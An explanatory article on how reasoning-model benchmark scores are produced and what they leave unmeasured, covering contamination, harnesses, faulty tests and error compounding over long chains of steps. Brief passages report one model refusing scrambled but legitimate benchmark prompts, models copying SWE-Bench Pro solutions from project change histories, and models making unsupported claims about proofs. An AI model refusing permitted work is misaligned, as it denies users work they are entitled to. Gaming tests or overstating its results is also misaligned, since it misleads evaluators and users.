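# Benchmark scores and sustained open-ended reasoning in language models

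## Reasoning models, benchmark scores and sustained reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The strongest ones are now reasoning models, which their developers have trained to write out a long working before they give an answer. Models are usually compared on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an automatic way of marking the answers. Reasoning models score close to full marks on many hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming, but people who give them a long project, or a job with no right answer, often rate them less highly. Whether these accounts contradict the scores depends on what a benchmark score measures, and so on how a model reaches an answer and which part of that process is marked.

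### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are small units of text: a short word, a piece of a longer one, a digit or two, a comma. At each step the network takes all the text so far and computes a number *z* for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T, the temperature, sets how widely the probability is spread across tokens. A low T puts nearly all of it on the most probable token, while a high T gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Some set-ups first narrow the choice to the most probable tokens that together make up a share *p* of the total probability (the "top-p" setting). Because each token is drawn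 at random, the same model can produce different reasoning, and sometimes a different answer, when given the same question twice.

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer at once has little room to work anything out. A model that writes first gets more passes through the network, and each intermediate result it writes down becomes input for the next step. This is the theory, but how far models actually use the text in this way is a separate question and harder to answer.

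Developers train models to write useful workings largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a known answer, and a program rewards the attempts whose final answers are correct. Training then makes the tokens in rewarded attempts more probable and those in the others less probable. Over many problems, the model develops habits that raise its success rate, such as trying a second method or checking a sum, even though nobody has written out solutions for it. The method needs an automatic check, so it suits mathematics and code better than letters of advice. In the method's simplest form, the reward depends only on the final answer. A benchmark with an answer key applies much the same check, so its score is close to the quantity that training increased.

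Developers and users can also get better answers from a trained model by using more computation on each question. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two-thirds* describes two ways to do this with a 2025 model from the American company Anthropic. The first is to raise the model's effort setting. On a programming benchmark, the model beat the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 percentage points at high effort, and matched it at medium effort while using far fewer tokens. The second is to run several attempts in parallel and pick the best. On Anthropic's hiring test for engineers, the model outscored every human candidate with parallel attempts and tied with the best candidate without them.

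### One question from prompt to mark

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a school competition that has become a common benchmark. Each exam has 15 questions, every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, and there is no partial credit (Art of Problem Solving, *2025 AIME I Problems*). Evaluators usually combine the year's two exams into a set of 30 questions, which *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, describes.

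The first problem of the 2025 AIME I asks for the sum of all bases *b* greater than 9 for which 17 divides 97 when both are written in base *b*. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent contests, puts the problem in a short prompt with instructions to reason step by step, put the final answer in a box, and expect an integer between 0 and 999. The model then writes its working, token by token. Good working would look much like the solution in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*. In base *b*, 17 means *b* + 7 and 97 means 9*b* + 7. Since 9*b* + 7 = 9(*b* + 7) − 56, *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7 exactly when it divides 56. The divisors of 56 that leave *b* positive are 8, 14, 28 and 56, which give *b* = 1, 7, 21 and 49. Only 21 and 49 are greater than 9, and their sum is 70.

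The grader then finds the final answer, compares it with the key and records a 1. It ignores the working, so a model that did all the algebra correctly but forgot the condition on *b* would answer 78 and get a 0, the same as a model that wrote nonsense. A lucky guess of 70 would get a 1. The comparison has to allow for differences in format, because the contest key has "070" and most models will write "70". Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, which uses a practice version of the exam, has the model end on a line with its answer, and a second language model judges whether that answer matches the key.

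AIME no longer separates the best models from one another. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting a score of 100% for GPT-5.2 on the 2025 set, though Buntz (2025) cautions in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* that the figure came from the vendor.

### The harness, and what the average hides

Harder benchmarks give the model more resources. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Its top tier, Tier 4, contains the exceptionally difficult ones, and problems at the upper end of the collection can take a specialist several days. The model works inside a harness, which is software that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the harness lets the model run Python code as often as it likes within a limit of 1,000,000 tokens for the whole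 conversation, but forces it to submit at 660,000 tokens. The model submits a Python function that returns the answer, and the grader gives 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong or missing.

Such details change scores. The log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch multiplied the token budget by ten in November 2025 because models kept running into the old limit. A much starker case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built to test how efficiently a system picks up new skills. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for one model. With the foundation's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and condensed long conversations,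 it scored 99.9% at a lower cost, so such scores measure the model and harness together.

The headline number is usually pass@1, the average share of single attempts that succeed. With N questions, n attempts at each and c_i successes on question i, it is

pass@1 = (1/N) · Σ_i (c_i / n)

A score of 50% can come from a model that always solves the same half of the questions or from one that solves every question on half its attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* shows some inconsistency between two 2025 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight of the 48, four of them in both runs. One run used the public web app and the other used Epoch's own harness, so some of the difference may not be due to chance. Eight out of 48 is the pass@2 figure, where pass@k means the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The choice of *k* can change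 the score considerably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code.

### Long tasks and open-ended tasks

Work can be harder than an exam question because it is long or because it has no right answer, and people who complain about models often conflate the two.

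Sustained reasoning is reasoning over many dependent steps, where an early error can spoil what follows. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports an example that Anthropic gave at the launch of its model Claude Fable 5.2. A thousand copies of the model, working as agents, took 30 hours to convert an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A faulty definition near the start of such a proof would undermine many of the later parts that depend on it. But the result is very easy to check, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each step. The agents could also, in principle, use the checker as they worked, a considerable help that most long projects don't offer.

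An open-ended task has a goal that isn't fully specified and a result that no answer key can grade. Such a task can be short. For example, a shop owner might ask a model for two sentences that turn down a supplier without damaging the relationship, which would take perhaps forty tokens. There are many decent replies and many poor ones, but string comparison can't distinguish them because the quality of a reply depends on the supplier, the history between the two firms and the owner's taste.

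Epoch AI also keeps a collection of unsolved mathematical problems that have resisted serious attempts by mathematicians. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that a problem is included only if a computer can verify the solution. These problems are open in the sense that nobody knows the answer, but they are not open-ended tasks, because the goal is exact and a program can check whether it has been met.

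Much real work is both long and open-ended. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes another of Anthropic's demonstrations, in which an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated over 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop. Booting is a partial check, but whether the system is well designed, or is what the engineer would have wanted on reflection, is a matter of judgment. A single demonstration that the developer picked is also weak evidence of how often such projects succeed. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize organisers acknowledge a similar limit in their own benchmark, cautioning that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

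### Where the scores stand

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows most clearly how fast scores have risen. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 6%, or three of 48 problems, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market question that opened the same day. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. Epoch then corrected or dropped a number of faulty problems, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised set of 43, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Newer models have since raised scores on other tests. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence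 Index, which combines several benchmarks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. According to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it also answered 62.5% of the questions in a spreadsheet-analysis benchmark correctly on all five attempts, a stricter measure than pass@1.

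Small leads in this list deserve little weight. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work at a computer's command line, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at 64.6% in September, but a comparison in Hindustan Times gives it 68.1%. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra scores 9 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. That would put the new model just below the 74.6% of Mythos 5.2, Fable's less restricted counterpart, if the gain is added to the lower figure, and above it if added to the higher one. OpenAI's tables also report each model's best result at any effort setting, which may not be the setting a customer uses.

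### What the scores are evidence of

In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. On 27 of them, at least one of the three companies' model families had reached 80%. Most of the other 25 were new. Deveci and Ataman asked whether passing a benchmark demonstrates reasoning ability, or whether the field is tracking scores that no longer reflect the abilities they are meant to measure.

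"Reasoning ability" covers several things that could vary independently. Peak ability is the hardest problem a model can solve on a good attempt under favourable settings. Dependability is how regularly it succeeds on the same kind of problem. Length is how much connected work it can do before an error spoils the rest. Judgment is how well it does when the goal is vague and there is no answer key. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a commentary on the November release, describes a model with very high intelligence and very low wisdom, able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. That is one writer's verdict, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative. The description is at least coherent, and a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 doesn't rule it out. The question for everything that follows is which of the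 four such a score gives evidence of, and how strong that evidence is.

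## What a benchmark score leaves unmeasured

Psychologists often use questions to indirectly measure things they can't observe, such as personality traits. A test has construct validity if it measures the trait it was designed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, applies this idea to AI, arguing that a high score on a test of "intelligence" is evidence of intelligence only if the test has construct validity. Kearns (2026) makes a more practical argument in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, that a score on one mathematics benchmark matters to people who use a model only as a sign of whether the model can do mathematics.

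Leaked questions make a benchmark score too high, but a faulty grader can make it too low. A long list of complaints about benchmarks therefore doesn't by itself show that models are less capable than their scores suggest.

### Questions in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. AIME problems and solutions are posted online soon after each exam, so later models can answer some of them from memory. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of effort settings, reports a sign of this in one of Anthropic's Sonnet models. At low effort, the model answered two AIME 2025 problems correctly in about 10 tokens each, too few to contain any hidden working. On the same-numbered problems in the 2026 exam, which took place after Anthropic's stated training cutoff, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens, though its visible reply was still just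 a short final answer. The comparison covers only two pairs of problems, and the problems in each pair are different, so it is a warning sign but doesn't measure how many of the model's marks came from recall.

Developers can also fit a model to an exam without training on its questions, if they keep adjusting a training method until the score on that exam goes up. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested a large group of small open models under uniform conditions. A training method called LIMR had raised one model's score on the 2024 AIME from 20.7% to 30.7%, but on the 2025 AIME the trained model scored 7.8%, below the original's 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. Leaked questions from 2024 would produce the same pattern, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

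### The error in a 30-question score

Even a clean exam gives an imprecise score if it is short. Suppose a model gets 80% on a contest of N = 30 questions. If those questions are a random sample of the ones the setters might have written, the standard error (roughly, how far the score typically lies from the model's true success rate on such questions) is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073

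or about 7 points. A 95% interval extends about 14 points either side, from 66% to 94%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

Running the same exam repeatedly can help less than one might expect. Let p_i be the model's chance of solving question i, and n the number of attempts at each question. Then

SE² = [Var(p_i) + mean(p_i(1 − p_i)) / n] / N

and extra attempts shrink only the second term. If the model has an 80% chance on every question, the first term is zero and ten attempts cut the error from 7.3 points to 2.3. If instead it always solves 24 of the questions and always fails the other six, every run gives exactly 80%, yet the error is still 7.3 points, because another set of 30 questions might have contained more or fewer of the kind it fails. The Chinese developer DeepSeek averages its scores over 64 runs. This removes most of the luck within an exam and none of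 the luck in the choice of exam.

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much a model's score on the same exam varies by chance. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. In the text of their paper, they report a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. The 15 looks too high. If the draws for different questions are independent, the standard deviation on 30 questions can't exceed 9.1 points, and the largest value for the 2024 AIME in their own results table is 8.9. The 15 may be the difference between the best and worst runs.

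Settings affected scores about as much as seeds did. Changing the temperature alone moved some scores by up to 15 points, and running one model on five computer clusters gave results up to 8 points apart. Differences this large can produce a spurious research finding. The developers of OpenRS, a family of small models, had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several mathematics benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement when they averaged over repeated runs in a standard set-up.

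Many of these models score around 30% on the AIME, and sampling error is largest near the middle of the scale. At 97% on 30 questions, the standard error is only about 3 points. Sampling error is therefore a minor problem for the claim that a leading model does very well on contest problems, but a serious one for the claim that it beats its nearest rival.

### Changed wording and several problems at once

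If a score reflects skill at mathematics, a change in a problem's wording shouldn't matter much. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this with GSM-Symbolic, which turns school word problems into templates and generates variants from them. Changes such as new values or an added clause could cut accuracy by more than 60%, according to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field. That figure describes the models of 2024 and covers two different tests. New values test whether the model can redo the calculation, and an added clause with an irrelevant number tests whether it can ignore that number.

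Results from 2026 are milder. *Magenta* (2026), a paper on connecting language models to a proof checker, had one model paraphrase every AIME 2026 problem while keeping the quantities and the answer. The larger of the two models tested fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, and the smaller from 80.0% to 70.0%. These drops are one and three questions out of 30, and a second run on the original wording could plausibly have produced drops as large. With the proof checker connected, both models scored 100% on both versions.

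In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised AIME problems far more heavily. They reversed the words, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid or wove two problems together, and in nearly every case gave the model the rule for undoing the change. Averaged over 13 such changes, GPT-5.4 lost 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, while some openly released models lost about half their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process the prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect its safety filters mistook them for attacks. A refusal gets the same 0 as a wrong answer, so the score doesn't show whether a model was unable to decode the scrambled text or refused to try.

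Rewriting a problem can also make its reference answer wrong. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RePro*, examined three earlier methods of automatic rewriting and found that roughly 5% to 20% of the new problems had wrong reference answers. A model could solve every new problem and still be marked wrong on up to a fifth of them, which would look like a loss of ability. Zhou and colleagues kept only rewritten problems whose answers had a machine-checked proof, and several of the small models they tested still lost accuracy. Some of the sensitivity to rewriting is therefore real, at least in small models, though these rewrites changed numbers and structure as well as wording.

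A benchmark normally presents one problem at a time, which is easier than most work. *REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) put several problems in each prompt, with every problem appearing once in each position. On easy school problems, the score of DeepSeek-R1, a leading open reasoning model of early 2025, hardly changed, from 96.20% to 96.16%. On the 2024 AIME, with two to five problems per prompt, it fell from 81.66% to 52.49%. The method also separated two smaller models that had scored similarly on a set of 500 mathematics problems given singly, at 93.0% and 94.6%, but scored 66.75% and 88.97% when the problems were grouped.

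Pan and colleagues attribute much of the loss on REST prompts to needlessly long reasoning. The problems in each prompt are unrelated, so a mistake in the first can't spoil the second. Lack of space isn't the main cause either, since raising the output limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000 made almost no difference. Golikov and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, putting several ordinary problems in a prompt and scoring only the last. Every open model they tested did worse than on single problems, while the leading commercial models held up better. Single-problem scores therefore overstated how well the models of 2025 could handle several problems in one prompt, but the overstatement is probably smaller for the best models now.

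### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harness accounts for most of the gap, but the two scores also come from different effort settings. ARC Prize ran the model at six effort settings with each harness, and each headline score is the best of the six.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter harness |
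|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The official and adapter harnesses differ in what the model can still use on its next turn. An ARC-AGI-3 game comes without instructions, so a player must learn the rules by trying things over many turns. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness in July discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, leaving it with a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The adapter harness prevents both losses.

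When OpenAI prevented the same losses in its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra show the same effect.

The standard result measures how well a model plays when it must decide what to write down. Every developer's model uses the same plain interface, so this result is the fairer basis for comparing companies. The adapter result measures the model together with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what people get when they use OpenAI's own products. Scores from the two setups can't be meaningfully compared with each other. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% adapter score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard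 harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

The 62.7% score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline, so it isn't the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games. Some of the apparent inability to learn during a long game was due to lost memory. But in the standard runs, Astra's own notes didn't fully replace the reasoning that the harness discarded, even at maximum effort.

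### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. The model reads a bug description and edits the code, and it succeeds if the edited code passes tests that the model never sees. The developers of each project wrote the tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works equally well can fail.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its older model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features that nobody had asked for. OpenAI picked these tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the rate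 doesn't apply to the other 362. The faulty tasks still make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, compared with the best published score at the time of 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new parameter, edit_only, that the task description didn't mention, and the model's chain of thought shows it recalling which software version had introduced the parameter. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each reproduced details of the original fix for some of them.

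The two faults can offset each other. A model might write correct code for 90 tasks in 100. Strict tests would reject 16 of its solutions, but if the model remembers the names the tests demand for six of those, it scores 80. A model that solves 80 tasks on a benchmark with fair tests and no leaks gets the same score. Nobody can tell from the score alone which model earned it, or whether the model's real ability is higher or lower than the score suggests.

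OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The company's automated review judged 200 of those tasks broken, and its human reviewers judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit by a user of the forum LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The top model passed about 587 tasks, but even on OpenAI's lower count of broken tasks only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes, since the human reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was a test that let incomplete fixes through. Copying may explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular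 AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models took their solutions from the projects' own change histories.

### Tasks a machine can mark

Benchmark builders also prefer tasks that a program can grade. The set that *USA* describes from the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament omits every problem that asks for a proof or a construction, which leaves 33. Stricter checking removes more problems. When Zhou and colleagues required a machine-checked proof of each answer, their method produced usable versions of 88% of the easy school problems but only 59% of a harder set. The yield for AIME problems was so low that they gave up on them. Their filter therefore favours easier problems, on which models already do well.

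Models can do well at tasks that a benchmark's builders left out. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper from the MathArena project, reports results on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. GPT-5.4 scored 95%, and the grades that models gave the proofs were close to those that people settled on after reviewing them. But the paper warns that in research, models tend to make unsupported claims about proofs, which is dangerous for a user who lacks the expertise to notice. Proofs are also either right or wrong, unlike much of the work people do.

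### What the correlation between benchmarks establishes

Still, models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, even though the benchmarks have different faults. Scores wouldn't agree so well if they mostly reflected leaked answers and luck. Kearns makes the related point that many separate measurements of the same ability should give a better estimate than any one of them, even if each is flawed.

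The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on this agreement, because it combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. A standard way to build such an index comes from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and fits all of them so that

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the scores on record. A good fit means that one number per model predicts most of its results, including results on benchmarks of the same kind that it hasn't yet taken. It is hard to square that with the view that scores are meaningless.

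Benchmark scores can correlate with one another without measuring reasoning. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among schoolchildren of different ages because both increase as children grow up. Kearns finds something similar in scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models. When he applied the usual statistical methods, the main factor behind the scores appeared to largely reflect model size. Larger models did better at nearly everything, so their scores would correlate even if the tests measured separate abilities. His own method, which accounts for size first, predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately.

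Averaging also removes only the faults that differ between benchmarks. If nearly all of them use tasks that a program can mark and that take a few hours at most, combining fifty of them does not remove that bias. The correlation is therefore weak evidence even of which of two models is better at open-ended work, because it does not cover tasks missing from the data.

The case is stronger for long tasks with a checkable result, since these have more in common with benchmark questions. A model with a higher C will probably do better at a week-long programming project than one with a lower C. How often either model would finish depends on the D and a of week-long projects, which can't be estimated from results on short questions, however many there are.

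## How errors accumulate over a long chain of steps

How often a model finishes a long task depends partly on how often it gets a single step right. The simplest theory of this relationship shows why a model that answers 99% of short questions correctly can still fail most tasks that need a few hundred correct steps in a row.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a task has n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p regardless of what happened on the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is p multiplied by itself n times:

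P(success) = p^n

To find the length H at which the success rate has fallen to s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

H = ln s / ln p

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this gives 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. With p = 0.999 it gives about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

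When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, ln p is roughly −(1 − p), so a chain has a 50% chance of success at a length of about 0.693 / (1 − p) steps. Halving the error rate therefore doubles this length. Raising accuracy from 99.0% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 347. A benchmark of one-step questions would show the same gain of 0.1 percentage points for both.

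*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time has a 50% chance of completing one step without an error. To have the same chance over 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, it needs an accuracy per step of 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Each doubling in length therefore takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before.

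The same formula can also make success on long outputs look very unlikely. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, considers a 10,000-token answer in which every token must be right. At 99.99% accuracy per token, the answer succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, less than 0.005% of the time. Lawsen objects that this calculation assumes models can't adapt to their own limitations. The calculation also treats every token as a step that could ruin the answer, although most sentences would still be correct with a different word. The formula is only as reliable as the definition of a step and the estimate of p, and on long tasks an error of a few hundredths of a percentage point in p changes the prediction a lot.

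### A task with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested the formula's assumptions with a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the experimenters name a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The task therefore requires only execution, which means carrying out steps that somebody else has chosen.

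The study tested two families of open models from 2025, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and instructed them to answer without showing any working. All but the two smallest got the first turn right nearly every time. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been the same on every turn, that accuracy would have been at most about 95.5%.

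The first turn is easier than the rest, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. When Sinha and colleagues tested the parts separately, models stayed close to perfect on lookup alone and on adding two given numbers. The main difficulty was keeping track of a running total. Models slowly got worse when they had to add each new number to the total, and worse still when they also had to look the number up.

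### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant. This might be because a long conversation is harder for a model to use, or because the model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

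Both the length of the task and earlier errors reduced accuracy. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models did worse on turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after a correct history, so greater size largely solved the problem of length. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since the likely continuation of a list of wrong totals is another wrong total.

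Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's error-free runs were so short, though. A run counts as a success only if it contains no mistakes, so it has already failed before an earlier error can cause a later one. If h_i is the chance that step i goes wrong when every step before it was right, then

P(success) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n)

which equals p^n when every h_i is the same. Mistakes after the first one don't appear in this product. Self-conditioning matters in work where a single mistake isn't fatal, because it turns one bad step into several and makes recovery less likely.

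Sinha and colleagues also looked for signs of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read another team's notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled it. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They admit that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in these tasks are correct. An agent may also repeat a bad plan for other reasons, so these percentages are weaker evidence than the experiment with edited histories.

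### Reasoning before each step

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of errors in the history, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue whatever text comes before and more inclined to get the task right. Or the models may be working out each turn from scratch, since the software removes their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning doesn't refer back to previous answers.

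Prompting for a chain of thought didn't have the same benefit. Gemma 3 models prompted to reason this way were still less accurate after a history full of errors. This comparison is less clean because the experimenters had to generate the earlier reasoning with a program.

Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues listed many words in one prompt and searched for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. The leading reasoning models of mid-2025 managed hundreds or thousands, depending on the model. The values in the last column below were calculated by applying the compounding formula to these results, not measured.

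| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini's, although their implied per-step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is the paper's strongest example of how a tiny difference at each step can become a large one over a whole task.

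Addition is an easy test because the numbers can be added in any order, and a network could in principle learn to add many at once. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with chains of 2×2 matrices, where the order of multiplication matters. No model could multiply even two matrices without a chain of thought, and reasoning again helped substantially.

Models have since become better at answering without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates the task length, measured by the time a person would need, at which a model fails half the time if it can't write a chain of thought. The estimate is about 0.8 minutes for GPT-4o and about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5, whose 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes. The interval is wide because GPT-5.5 solves nearly all the easiest problems and also does well on some that take people much longer.

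### Three kinds of step

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fitted the compounding formula to three tasks in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*. They varied the number of steps from 5 to 50 and ran each model 40 times at each length. In the grid task, the model tracks a 3×3 grid of numbers through a series of rotations, swaps and shifts. In the variables task, it tracks seven variables as instructions change their values, which must all be different digits. In the social-logic task, ten agents form alliances and rivalries one at a time, and each new relationship can imply others. The model has to work out all the implied relationships and then answer a question about two of the agents.

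The paper is from 2026, but the five models are older, and Chapra and colleagues had no access to specialised reasoning models. These are the fitted values of p:

| Model | Grid | Variables | Social logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.929 | 0.987 | 0.863 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.930 | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek chat | 0.924 | 0.955 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.688 | 0.634 | too low to estimate |
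| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.634 | 0.767 | too low to estimate |

On the grid and variables tasks, the three stronger models had an accuracy per step between 0.92 and 0.99. Differences within that range have a large effect over 50 steps. Claude solved 55% of the 50-step variables problems, close to the 52% predicted by its accuracy per step (0.987^50), but only 10% of the 50-step grid problems. In the variables task, the models often did the arithmetic correctly but lost track of the rule that the variables must hold different digits. Violations of this rule made up 69.5% of all failures on that task.

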